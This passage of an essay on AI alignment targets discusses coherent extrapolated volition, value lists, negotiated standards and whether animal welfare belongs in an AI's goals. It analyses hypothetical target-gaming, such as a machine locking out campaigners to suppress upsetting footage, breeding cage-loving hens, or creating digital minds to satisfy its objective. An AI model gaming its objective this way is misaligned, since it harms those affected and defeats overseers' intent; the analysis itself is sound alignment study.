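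But ignoring the strength of feelings can also help unshared values, because a vote counts people's endorsement of truth or justice in full, however weakly they feel about it. If sixty of the hundred townspeople judge that the machine should tell the truth, truth wins the vote, although the lie would make people happier in total. A vote works worst for people whose situation the majority doesn't understand, such as the students who need the grant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that if most of the people labelling text for harm don't recognise antisemitic tropes, a system trained on their labels will almost certainly cause harm. As remedies, they discuss choosing labellers from the groups that a harm affects most directly and, for serious disagreements, giving all the weight to the person who objects most strongly.

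Developers can also train a model to detect disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues had a model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on comparisons in which half the labellers had judged how helpful an answer was and half how harmless it was, but the data given to the model didn't show which. On prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Scoring each answer by the very bottom of its predicted range instead reduced this to 13.4%, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers to harmless questions.

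In the example of A and B, such a model might detect that A divides people, though it couldn't measure how much the ten would lose. A cautious machine could then avoid A, but it would be equally cautious about anything else that a few people strongly disliked, including an honest answer.

### What people would want on reflection

Judgements can be hasty or misinformed, so a designer might prefer the judgements that people would reach under better conditions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to humanity. An AI predicts what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they would like to be, and had grown up further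 together. It then acts on the wishes that agree with one another.

To do this, the machine would model people's minds and predict how their opinions would change as they learned, reflected and argued with one another. It would also track how reliable each prediction was. It would give less weight to a wish that is hard to predict or contradicts the person's other wishes, and it should be more careful with conclusions that would be hard to explain to the person as they are now.

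CEV handles commitment better than a happiness signal because it depends on what people would conclude rather than on their mood. The machine would take into account both Dana's considered view of the famine and any wish she had to be more moved by it. CEV was also meant to give minorities more influence than a vote does. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Strong emotion would add weight to a wish, but so would a settled philosophy, which a committed person with calm feelings has. Later in the same text, he made these rules optional because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace a poor first design.

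Whether minorities would need such rules depends on how much people would agree after reflection. Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect agreement. Some disputes rest on factual mistakes, some on poor reasoning, and some on impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King adds up. In the town, some of the ninety may like the comforting story only because they haven't considered what else the machine might hide from them.

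But people can care to different degrees without being mistaken. A man with little empathy could learn everything about a famine, think about it for years and still be content to care very little. Reflection might also weaken a minority's value instead of spreading it. After enough discussion, the ten truth-lovers might decide that a harmless local legend isn't worth a quarrel, and it would be unclear whether they had become wiser or just tired of arguing.

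Some interests also seem to come from how people live. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a huge random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, could eventually go blank. More knowledge alone probably wouldn't give the hunter the scientist's curiosity. He might acquire it if he grew up among scientists, but the scientist might also lose it if raised among hunters. The extrapolation's result could therefore depend on which shared upbringing the machine assumes.

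Yudkowsky asked what would happen if only 20% of people turned out to care about being nice. The other 80% might approve a rule allowing anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them, because they would lose nothing by it. They might even vote to exclude the 20% from any later decision. He would not let programmers rule out these outcomes in advance, because that would impose the programmers' own values on everyone else.

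As a safeguard, he considered a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and stop the machine but not edit its goals. After a bad result, programmers could try a small number of other designs, such as extrapolating an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. That would protect the 20%, but only by relying on the programmers' opinion of who is nice.

In a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky repeated that programmers should not directly give the machine their own values, and contrasted this approach with making "the AI want to make people happy". Twenty years on, nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation, or how to check an answer that people today might find baffling.

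### Naming the goods in advance

A few months before Yudkowsky's text, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed naming the values directly. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) looked for principles to guide a future in which technology transforms life and mind. He started with happiness, but objected that maximizing it might produce a universe of constant bliss with no thought, life or people. He therefore added growth, which he defined as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Happiness and growth together would still allow a machine to painlessly destroy unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with better ones, so Goertzel added choice. His final principle was to "maximize happiness, growth and choice".

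Choice protects minorities who want to be left alone. A hermit may stay a hermit even if company would make him happier. The machine could still override him, because Goertzel weighs choice against the other two goals. Choice offers less to people who want something shared to be true or fair. When two beings' wills conflict, Goertzel would side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall. If the town can have only one official history, it again gets the lie unless the truth produces enough growth.

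Goertzel considered putting choice first and using the other goods only to settle conflicts. He preferred to balance all three, partly because people might otherwise choose to live forever in private video-game worlds, unhappy and never growing.

Goertzel left compassion off his list because he thought a moderate amount of it would follow from the other goods. When Philip Sutton commented that a draft ignored the preservation of what already exists, Goertzel replied that he had left this out because it was "not all that important to me personally". Somebody who would give up a great deal to save an old language would presumably have written a different list. Goertzel accepted that reason alone can't settle which basic principles to adopt, but his own preferences are a weak basis for choosing them for everyone.

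Goertzel also disliked the alternative of starting from what most people believe. For example, most people believe in God and think this belief is good, but he felt responsible for keeping it out of any AI. When one person chooses the list of values, that person can exclude popular values as well as protect unpopular ones.

Yudkowsky criticised all such lists because human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and a machine given ten principles would ignore everything else people care about. It might, for instance, keep people safe but take away their liberty. He guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. Leaving a value off a list can do more damage than giving it a weak signal. Preserving an old language has some effect on a happiness signal, because a few people would grieve if it were lost, but it would have no weight in a list of goods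 that included neither happiness nor preservation.

The May 2026 paper by Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, describes four families of theories about a good life instead of giving a fixed list of values. The theories are based on happiness, satisfied desires, goods such as close relationships and understanding, and the exercise of virtues. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to draw on all four. They name some values that recur across cultures, including safety, relationships, control over one's own life and taking part in a moral community, but acknowledge that not every culture accepts even these.

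The paper proposes leaving much of the choice to users and communities. Developers would build several varied base models, and other organisations would adapt them to particular groups. People who value truth highly could choose an assistant that never softens bad news, and a religious minority could choose one that respects its teachings. The paper contrasts this approach with that of China, where the law requires generative AI to follow core socialist values set by the Communist Party.

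Letting each community choose its own goods does much less for outsiders than for its members. The citizens of a rich country could choose AI assistants that help them live well and never mention a famine abroad. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that promoting the flourishing of wealthy societies could harm poorer ones, and they want AI systems to mediate fairly between competing interests. But someone would then have to set rules for all the communities, including those that reject the rules. Laukkonen and colleagues ask who has the standing to define flourishing, but don't answer. They also concede that whatever values an AI promotes, many people will find them harmful or at least less than ideal.

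### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should respect its user's values, admit uncertainty about what the user wants and refuse to harm other people. Professional rules work similarly. A solicitor may not keep a widow's legacy, even if she would never find out and solicitors felt little about it, and nobody has to measure happiness or rank all human goods to apply that rule.

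They argue that people who disagree about what makes a life good can often still agree on such rules. On the more demanding version of their view, everyone affected by a standard should be able to accept the reasons for it, so a majority can't adopt a standard just because they would enjoy the results. Copyright holders might have a veto over copying, even if most users would like free stories. The ten truth-lovers would need to show that nobody could reasonably want a source of public information that lies when lying is pleasant, but they wouldn't need to outnumber the rest of the town or feel more strongly than the others.

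When people don't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the standards those people would accept in a hypothetical negotiation. Each group can use its own system if it hardly affects anyone else. Conflict remains where one group's system seriously harms another group. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope the groups would at least agree on minimum safety standards to avoid the worst outcomes.

People who aren't present have the most to lose from this arrangement. Starving people abroad and people who will be born in 2150 can't refuse to sign, so their interests depend on whether the negotiators are willing to imagine their objections. The standards also mostly limit what a system may do, so Dana's assistant could be honest, careful and harmless and still do nothing about the famine.

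Companies already write down standards for their models. Anthropic published a constitution of about eighty pages for its model Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024. OpenAI revises the spec partly in response to public feedback, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. One way to use such a document in training is to have a model criticise and revise its own answers using the written principles, then train it on the revised answers.

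OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes an attempt to let the public influence the company's standards. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the spec, and OpenAI made changes where they did not. Laukkonen and colleagues add that the company rejected some proposals as too risky, including customised political content and the generation of erotica. OpenAI reported changes to the written spec but did not report measuring any resulting change in a trained model.

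The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic had about 1,000 demographically representative people draft principles on an online platform, then fine-tuned a language model on those principles. The model showed less social bias and performed as well as before on ability tests. Public input can change a model's behaviour, but these results don't establish that the model served minorities' less familiar values any better.

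Surveys of this size reveal little about small groups. A random sample of 1,000 people will include about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. Unless the organisers look for them, those ten will hardly affect an average. Their reasons could have more influence than their votes. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) asked people to help write explicit criteria for judging answers to contested prompts. These criteria record why people prefer one answer to another. Scores based on the criteria helped predict rankings that had not been used to produce them, and revealed differences between OpenAI's models. In the college example, a single student could write that an answer leaves out how a poor applicant would pay, and a developer who had never thought of this might see at once that the student was right.

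### Neglected values and harmful wishes

Some wishes that a majority ignores don't deserve more weight. Suppose ten people would each gain 20 points from watching a stranger's humiliation, and the stranger would lose 100. Total welfare would rise by 100, so a machine that gave strong feelings their full weight would arrange the humiliation. The same rule correctly rejected option A, where ten people stood to lose 20 points each. Neither the strength of a minority's feelings nor its size can therefore show whether it holds a neglected value or a cruel one.

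Reflection can lead people to reject some cruel wishes. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to murder Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of what Fred really wants. This works because Fred already disapproves of his own motive. A man who enjoys cruelty and accepts that about himself might keep his cruel wishes however long he reflected. Hatreds also cancel out only when they have different targets. If most of a town hates the same family, the hatred adds up as goodwill does.

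A better test may be what a value demands of other people. The poorer students need a paragraph that others can skip, and the people who value truth want the machine not to lie to them, but the people who enjoy humiliating others need a victim. A standard that forbids assistants from helping to harm others would rule out that wish no matter how many people had it.

But important values can also impose heavy losses on people. The truth-lovers would deprive ninety neighbours of a story they enjoy, and the abolition of slavery cost slaveholders a great deal of money. Many slaveholders thought this was unjust. They had no right to what they lost, but that is a moral judgement, which nobody could derive from the size of their losses.

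Designers who are unsure of their moral judgement could require less agreement to block an action than to demand one, as Yudkowsky suggested for CEV. The stranger could then refuse to be humiliated, and the truth-lovers might be able to stop the lie. But the rule works badly when the harm is already happening. The abolitionists demanded a change, and the slaveholders would have used the rule to block it.

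## Whether animal welfare should be part of the target

The same rule would protect factory farms, because the animals in them can't demand anything and most of the people who could speak for them buy cheap eggs. Suppose a company keeps 1,000 hens in wire cages in a windowless shed. Machines feed the hens and collect the eggs, and nobody ever goes in. Whether an AI has any reason to care about these hens depends on how animals enter its target, which could happen in three ways.

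A target based on human happiness could include animal welfare indirectly, through the feelings of people who care about animals. When a dog is ill, its owner is miserable, so a machine trained to make the owner happy will fetch the vet. But if nobody sees the hens in an egg farm's shed, the shed affects the happiness signal only through people's enjoyment of the eggs. If a campaigner secretly films the hens and the footage upsets people, the machine could respond by giving the hens better lives or by fitting a better lock to keep campaigners out, and the lock is cheaper.

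Animals could also count through what humans would want on reflection, as in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The machine would work out what people would want if they had all the machine's information, including what happens to hens in a shed nobody has looked inside. The hens' fate would depend on how strongly people would object once they knew and had thought about it.

Alternatively, animals could count directly as moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. The hens' suffering would then lower the machine's score even if no human knew or minded. Only this approach gives the machine a reason to change the shed even if every human was fully informed and preferred to leave it alone.

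Few people share a concern for hens, so a machine that learns values from people's feelings will give that concern little weight. But unlike the widow who never learns of her legacy, the hens feel what is happening to them. A machine could get a strong signal by observing them, but it gets none because its designers pointed the cameras only at people.

### Animals in Hibbard's proposals

In Hibbard's designs, animal welfare counts mostly through people's feelings about it. In his 2005 paper, only humans' well-being counts, and animals come up mainly as evidence about minds. Hibbard mentions that researchers have found reinforcement learning in the brains of mammals, and he regrets that humans are not more like bonobos, which are much less violent towards strangers than other chimpanzees are. He also considered the happiness of machines. He wrote that the social contract should provide for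 it, but that all they should need is the fulfilment of serving humans well. His theory of mind gives at least as much reason to consider the happiness of a pig, whose brain also learns from rewards and which gets no fulfilment from serving humans.

The design that Hibbard (2006) defended on a mailing list also covers only humans. He wrote that people recognise long-term life satisfaction in those who are active, have love and meaningful work in their lives, and share intelligent conversation. A hen can be active and sociable, but she probably cannot judge how her life is going overall. Hibbard protected people from pleasure drugs by moving the target from momentary happiness to life satisfaction, but this made the target much harder to extend to animals.

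His 2008 wording covers all intelligent minds. It would include animals based on their intelligence, not their ability to suffer, so it would probably exclude the hens.

### The case for counting animals directly

Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes to change CEV so that it extrapolates the wishes of every sentient being, meaning every being that can have good or bad experiences. The goal of this Sentientist CEV is to fulfil what all present and future sentient beings would agree that they want, if they had much longer to think about it in more ideal circumstances. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

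1. Designers have to decide whose interests the machine counts, because the machine can't settle this for them.
2. Sentient beings matter morally, and a non-negligible chance that a being is sentient is enough reason to include it.
3. If a machine counts only one group's wishes, everyone else's interests depend on how much that group cares about them.
4. Humans would probably care less about animals on reflection than a group of humans would care about other humans.
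5. The harm that could result includes suffering on an astronomical scale.
6. Including the possible victims would make such suffering much less likely.
7. So designers have very strong reasons to include all sentient beings, if they are able to.

In *CEV*, Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argues that designers insert their own values wherever they draw the line around whom the machine extrapolates. He asks why it should extrapolate only living humans and not animals, dead humans or people who might have been born but never were. His argument seems right, and it makes limiting CEV to living humans a moral choice, even though that limit looks neutral. Drawing the line around sentience is just as much a moral choice. Designers therefore have to defend whichever boundary they choose, and the argument doesn't settle which one that should be.

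Moret's premise about chance is fairly modest. If there is a one-in-five chance that prawns feel pain, and nobody gains anything from boiling them alive, then that chance alone is a reason not to do it. The premise isn't enough to decide cases where people would gain something, because those also require deciding how much weight to give the prawns' welfare.

Moret supports the premise about excluded groups by imagining a machine that extrapolates the values of only the chief executive of the company that built it, or of only men. After long reflection, men might care about women's interests as much as their own, but hardly anyone would want women's future to depend on that if the designers could simply include women. Moret thinks leaving out animals is objectionable for the same reason.

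Exclusion may also be more dangerous for animals than for people. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and they already cause animals immense suffering for a small gain in taste. Moret asks readers to imagine that men had treated women as people now treat farm animals. A machine that extrapolated only men's values would then look much more dangerous than it does now.

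This is good evidence of how people behave now, but weaker evidence of how they would behave on reflection, because people who eat eggs seldom see how the hens are kept, and CEV is based on what people would want if they knew. A commenter on Tomasik's essay pointed out that the population that buys meat from factory farms also passes laws against cruelty to animals. Still, Moret's argument requires only that people would be fairly likely to give animals less concern than they are owed, even after reflection.

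The premise about astronomical suffering is the most speculative. A civilisation with very advanced AI might carry wild animals to other planets because people like nature, or run detailed simulations of evolution that contain suffering minds. Moret gives several reasons why non-humans would be more likely to be the victims. Digital minds may be easy to copy. A suffering population of wild animals sustains itself, whereas humans would rebel, seek help or stop having children. And it's often unclear whether an unfamiliar mind is suffering. A reader who distrusts arguments about other planets could drop this premise and still rely on the argument from factory farms, which already exist, though the reasons for including animals would then be strong rather than very strong.

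#### Extrapolating a squirrel

As in ordinary CEV, the machine would extrapolate models of the animals' minds and leave the animals unchanged. Moret argues that if this is possible for humans, it should also be possible for simpler minds, but admits that nobody has any idea what a squirrel would want after extrapolation.

It is also doubtful that a squirrel's extrapolated wishes would be its own. A woman who learns more and thinks longer can usually recognise her new opinions as an improvement on her old ones, but a squirrel that could follow an argument about the future of the planet would have very little in common with a real squirrel. Moret replies that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either. That is true, but humans at least have wishes about how to reflect.

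Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which contains Yudkowsky's later account of CEV, separates caring about animals' welfare from giving their extrapolated wishes a share of control. Moret's proposal joins the two. People might have good reason to care about animals' welfare and still regret giving them that control, because extrapolated animals might outvote humans and choose a world in which they rule over other suffering animals. Moret answers a similar worry about predators by pointing out that their prey would be included too, and that few wishes are stronger than the wish to escape intense suffering. This answer covers outcomes that involve a great deal of suffering, but not ones that are merely bizarre.

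Designers could avoid the problem by counting animals' welfare without extrapolating their wishes. The machine would then have a reason to reduce the hens' suffering without having to predict what a more intelligent hen would want. Most of Moret's argument still applies, because it is mainly about suffering.

#### Beings who do not exist yet

If the target counts future beings, the machine can exploit it, as in Hibbard's designs. Suppose 1,000 beings exist and the machine tries to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts. It could create a million digital minds that want only to see the colour blue, show them blue, and ignore the original thousand. Moret therefore has the machine follow the wishes of only the beings that exist when it makes a decision. It includes any new beings in its next decision. The original thousand would know that newcomers will share control, which gives them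 a reason not to create those minds.

The rule still allows suffering to begin. If humans wanted to fill another planet with wildlife, the machine might do so, and the animals' wishes would count only once they existed. Moret thinks the machine would then almost certainly end their suffering, because so many victims would oppose it. That would depend on the machine recognising the animals as sentient.

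### Whether humans have to agree

Most people would probably vote against giving animals' interests equal standing, which Yudkowsky treats as a serious objection to doing so. He wants a target that people can accept without fighting over who controls the machine. "Everyone now alive" is simple and obvious, and it includes everybody who might otherwise oppose the project. Animals are not funding the project or threatening to stop it. People who care about animals can use their own share of influence on the animals' behalf, and he thinks it is fair to require this of them.

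A comment on the Arbital page argues that the boundary is not so obvious. A rich woman might want people weighted by their present influence, an old-fashioned man might want to include everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children might want to include future generations. Each could find supporters. The commenter adds that equal weights are an odd choice if the purpose is to prevent conflict, because they take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needs.

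Yudkowsky also includes babies and members of uncontacted tribes, who can't oppose anything either. He says that ignoring powerless living people seems unkind, and that they will be present in the future the machine shapes. Moret points out that animals will be present too. Under the democratic principle that everyone affected by a decision has a claim to be represented in it, the hens have one too. Moret adds that a boundary drawn long ago, based on what people would then accept, would have excluded many powerless humans.

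Yudkowsky and Moret are answering partly different questions, since Yudkowsky asks which terms people could agree on and Moret asks which would be best. Moret accepts that the answers can differ, and that trying to include all sentient beings might provoke a backlash that left animals worse off than ordinary CEV would. That would be a good reason for a designer not to insist on including them, but it would not show that animals don't matter.

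Yudkowsky also argues that building animal welfare into the target could make a mistake permanent if animals don't deserve concern, whereas if they do, people's extrapolated wishes should reveal this. But leaving animals out would also make a mistake permanent if they deserve concern and people would never come to care. Yudkowsky concedes on the Arbital page that the same argument would let the project's contributors extrapolate only their own wishes, so he puts most weight on agreement.

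A practical objection, raised by Moret, is that a better target can make some accidents worse. A machine that values digital minds may create a great many of them, and if it fails to detect their suffering, the result could be worse than if it had never valued them. In the extreme case, a sign error would make the machine maximise the opposite of what all sentient beings want.

### Whether human concern would be enough

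An AI's target would not need to include animal welfare directly if humans' own wishes already protected animals. Moret attributes this view to the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who holds that human preferences include animals' well-being and that a machine would act on those preferences with more foresight than people do. Russell also doubts that people should build a machine that cares more about animals than they do.

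Yudkowsky's version depends on how strongly people hold their wishes. Suppose that, once they know about the shed, 5 people in 100 object to it with a strength of 10 each, while the other 95 prefer cheap eggs with a strength of 0.2 each. The objections total 50 and the preference for eggs totals 19, so the shed closes. If a superintelligence could make identical eggs without hens, the 95 would lose nothing by closing the shed, and even a weak objection would be enough to close it. He thinks few people would gain much from hurting animals in such a world, so a small, determined minority should be enough to protect the animals.

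Giving strong wishes extra influence can also help the cruel. A 2023 addition to the Arbital page credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in one way of doing this, in which groups bargain and, if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people really want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Without agreement, everyone else can expect

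0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

which is worse than getting nothing. The 1% could therefore demand control of the whole future in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out such a starting point. So a designer who relies on an animal-loving minority needs a bargaining rule that gives power to those who want to prevent suffering without giving it to those who want to cause it.

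Human concern is also less reliable for wild animals. People who would happily stop keeping hens in cages may love wilderness as it is. *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post ASI futures* questions how confident anyone can be that no living person would, on reflection, want to keep parts of nature and the animals in them unmodified. Tomasik likewise lists people who want to preserve nature from interference or spread life through the universe regardless of suffering. He expects some of them to keep these wishes however long they reflect, just as people still disagree about abortion after long thought on both sides.

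Tomasik concluded that CEV would produce values he didn't like and would almost certainly never happen, because armies and companies would build the first very capable AI to serve themselves. He preferred to spread concern for wild animals before that AI was built. He later became more sympathetic to CEV as a compromise, writing that "the best should not be the enemy of the good", but remained uneasy about the values it might produce. His earlier advice does not depend on rejecting CEV, since having more people who care about animals would help animals with or without it.

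In March 2026, the EA Forum, a site for people trying to find the most effective ways of doing good, held *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026). Users voted on the statement that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, goes well for humans, it will go well for animals. Tremlett (2026) collected the voters' reasons in *AGI & Animals*. One participant described the final vote as leaning slightly towards disagreement, with clusters at "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree".

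The voters could find evidence for both sides in history. Technology has been good for people but terrible for farm animals, because it made factory farming possible. Erich Grunewald replied that people's values towards animals have improved, but that cheaper technology outweighed the improvement. He expects this to reverse once meat substitutes become good and cheap enough. Elif Özdemir was less hopeful. She argued that humanity already resembles a misaligned superintelligence from an animal's point of view, and that nobody working on AI safety assumes greater intelligence makes a system kinder.

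Peter Wildeford distinguished two readings of the statement. In the first, animals benefit by luck, because rapid growth will probably follow if humans do well, and factory farming may die out because it is inefficient. In the second, whatever makes AI safe for humans also makes it care about animals. The first could be true even if the second is false. He worried that developers would align AI with the human values of 2025, so that the animals' future would depend on how those values happened to develop.

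Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, tried to put a number on the answer for artificial superintelligence (ASI). He gave a 30% chance to futures with enough time to solve alignment thoroughly, for example by something like CEV, and thought such a solution would be good for animals with a probability of 80%. He gave 15% to futures in which today's methods turn out to work, and put the chance of a good result for animals there at 50%. Given that alignment succeeds, this makes

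(0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50) ÷ 0.45 = 0.70

Dickens calls the post speculation, and the inputs are guesses, but the worry behind the gap between 80% and 50% is reasonable. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would at least have taken into account what people think of factory farming when they reflect, whereas a method that only satisfies their present wishes would take into account their liking for eggs but not those reflective views.

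### Wild animals and vast interventions

Most animals are wild, so an AI that counted every sentient being's welfare would spend much of its effort on wild animals. It might treat their diseases or feed them in winter. It might also use gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population, to end predation. Many people would find this monstrous, and some consider that reason enough to leave animals out of the target.

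Consider a pond in which a pair of frogs produces 1,000 tadpoles. Two survive to adulthood and have pleasant lives worth 5 points each. The other 998 starve or get eaten within days, at −0.1 each. The total is

2 × 5 − 998 × 0.1 = −89.8

and a machine that simply adds up welfare would conclude that the pond would be better without frogs. If tadpoles feel nothing, the total is +10 and the machine should leave the frogs alone. The figures are invented, but many species do produce far more young than can survive, and Moret cites several authors who think that suffering may predominate in nature. Whether the machine drains the pond depends on a fact about tadpoles that nobody knows.

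This gives designers a good reason not to let a machine maximise its best guess about animal welfare, but it doesn't justify giving tadpoles zero weight, since that is also a guess. Designers could include animals and still forbid large or irreversible interventions, much as a doctor may care about a patient and still need consent to operate. Dickens makes a related point about farming, that an AI willing to act drastically on its own ethical views could be catastrophic if its goal were even slightly wrong.

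Even with such a limit, a machine that never interferes with nature may still help people create biospheres on other planets. One voter in the 2026 debate feared that this would multiply wild animals' suffering many times over. A designer who forbids vast interventions should therefore decide whether creating an ecosystem counts as one.

### Hens that enjoy their cages

A machine rewarded for the satisfaction of people or hens has a reason to make them easier to satisfy. Suppose welfare runs from −1 to 1 and caged hens score −0.5. Moving them to a field would raise this to 0.3 but take a lot of land. Breeding a strain that likes cages would raise it to 0.8 and take no extra land. If the machine counts only the hens' measured happiness, it will breed the new strain and keep the cages. It might then fill more sheds, since every contented hen adds to the total.

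*What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, by the animal welfare organisation Anima International, lists options that future AI might offer, including meat grown from cells, animal bodies without brains, and animals engineered to enjoy factory farms. A shed of hens that really enjoyed themselves would be a large improvement on today's sheds, and a hedonist might have no remaining objection.

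Breeding hens that don't want a field is also harder to criticise than what the assistant did to Martin, because he lost an ambition he had, while these hens never had the wish. Someone who objects must say that a good life for a hen includes scratching, exploring and bathing in dust, even if she has no wish to do so. That objection again relies on the idea of flourishing, which a machine that reads only feelings won't learn.

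An old defence of meat eating raises the same difficulty. *Taking Life* (2011), an essay on the ethics of killing animals, calls it the replaceability argument and notes that writers such as Michael Pollan have revived it. The argument is that farmers would breed far fewer animals if nobody ate meat, so the life of the next animal makes up for the loss to the one that dies, provided the next life is as pleasant. A machine that maximises total happiness would apply this argument to any animal it could replace. If the new strain scored 0.8 and the old hens would have scored 0.3 in the field, it would kill the old hens and replace them because total happiness would rise.

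Hibbard's repair for humans is hard to extend to hens, because a hen can't look at a predicted future and rate it. In his design, guardians do this for children, but a caged hen's closest equivalent to a guardian is the farmer, whose interests may conflict with hers. Under Moret's rule, those who already exist decide who comes next. This would give present hens some influence, if anyone could work out their extrapolated wishes. Humans would have influence too, and they might favor bringing contented hens into existence.

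The bred hens may not even be happy. If the machine judges welfare by distress calls and keeps breeding from the quietest birds, it will select some that are content and some that suffer without calling, and the score will improve in both cases.

### Measuring and weighing animal welfare

A hen can't say how she feels, so a person would have to label the recordings used to train a program to interpret hens' calls, usually according to the situation. If the person labels every call from a cage as unhappy, the program will learn the person's opinion of cages. The program might still help detect pain or fright, where people can be fairly confident of the label, but it would be of little help in judging whether a quiet hen in a cage has a life worth living.

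Better measurements of animal welfare could also make animals' lives worse. Federica Monte warned in Tremlett's thread that farms might use AI to monitor disease and stress just closely enough to pack more animals in. The measurements would be accurate, but the farm would use them to increase egg production.

Even a perfect reading of each hen would not tell a machine how to compare her with a person. Suppose a farming practice lowers the welfare of 1,000 hens by 0.5 each and raises that of ten people by 1 each, with every individual scored on the scale of its own species. If one unit for a hen is worth w units for a human, the net effect is

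10 × 1 − 1,000 × 0.5 × w = 10 − 500w

This is zero when w is 0.02, so the practice is a net loss if a hen's unit counts for more than a fiftieth of a person's.

One approach to choosing w is to estimate each species' welfare range, the distance between the best and the worst that its members can feel, as a share of the human range. Researchers then adjust this for the chance that the species feels nothing at all. Anima International reports estimates from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, whose work on this it considers leading:

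| Animal | Middle estimate (human = 1) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

If the shed held 1,000 shrimps instead of hens, the practice would be a net loss on the middle estimate, at 10 − 15.5 = −5.5. But the range for shrimps runs from zero to above the human value, and its upper end is higher than the pig's. That uncertainty makes the middle estimate a weak basis for decisions about billions of animals.

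Estimates for chickens are no more precise. Anima International cites Vasco Grilo, who estimates that the human welfare range is between 1 and about 100,000 times that of a chicken. So w could be anywhere from 1 to 0.00001, and the practice could result in anything from a loss of 490 to a gain of almost 10.

Part of the disagreement is about what evidence to use. Some researchers weight animals by their number of neurons, raised to a power n. A person has roughly 400 times as many neurons as a hen, so if n is 1, a hen's weight is 1 ÷ 400 = 0.0025 and the practice is a net gain of 8.75. If n is 0.5, her weight is 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05 and the practice is a net loss of 15. If neurons have nothing to do with the capacity for feeling, n is 0 and a hen counts as much as a person. Anima International's author is only 55% confident that n should be below 1, and doubts whether the formula is sensible at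 all.

If a designer averages over the uncertainty about w, the choice of unit can determine whether the practice counts as a serious loss or a large gain. Suppose w is equally likely to be 1 or 0.001. Measured in human units, a hen's unit is worth about 0.5 on average, so the hens lose about 250 and the people gain 10. Measured in hen units, a person's unit is worth either 1 or 1,000, which averages 500.5, so the people gain 5,005 and the hens lose 500. People know from experience how much human pain matters, which is some reason to use the human unit. But with that unit, a modest chance that hens feel as much as people do will settle nearly every decision in the hens' favour.

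Pain also varies in severity. Anima International mentions one possible rule that treats a minute of excruciating pain as equal to 100 hours of annoying pain. Under that rule, ten minutes of excruciating pain at slaughter outweigh 41 days of annoying pain in a cage, so a machine would improve the slaughterhouse first. If a minute equaled only one hour, the machine would improve the cage first.

This uncertainty doesn't justify giving animal welfare a weight of zero, but it does mean that a machine can't learn the weight from a happiness signal, however accurate. The signal measures how a hen is doing on a hen's scale, so someone has to decide how that scale compares with a human's.

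### How current AI systems treat animals

Developers have begun to mention animals in the standards they write for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes the welfare of animals and of all sentient beings among the many values the model should weigh. Dickens finds it unclear what this would lead to. He guesses that an AI following the constitution would not ban factory farming against the wishes of the people it works for, and he is unsure whether it should.

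In spring 2026, a team led by the person who wrote Anima International's post tested how current models treat animal welfare. Most models called it an important concern when asked directly, and many also named it when asked only for the most important moral issues in the world. They differed more in how often they noticed that an ordinary request would affect animals, and most in whether they would stand up for animals when this conflicted with something else or when the user pushed back.

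The pattern resembles Dana's attitude to the famine. A model can rank animal welfare highly in conversation and give it almost no weight when somebody wants a cheap supplier of eggs. Tests that only ask models for their opinions will therefore overstate how well the models protect animals. Jasmine Brazilek's benchmark, which the debate week's page lists as *Your AI Travel agent would book you a bullfight*, tests for compassion implicit in an AI agent's actions.

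Anima International doubts that current training can give a model precise moral weights. A developer can teach a model to consider hens, but probably can't teach it to give them a moral weight of 0.02 rather than 0.01. The organization suggests training on many practical cases with fairly uncontroversial answers. An AI that buys food for a company should choose higher-welfare eggs if the extra cost is reasonable, and one that helps develop cosmetics should avoid painful animal experiments unless the alternatives would cause considerable harm.

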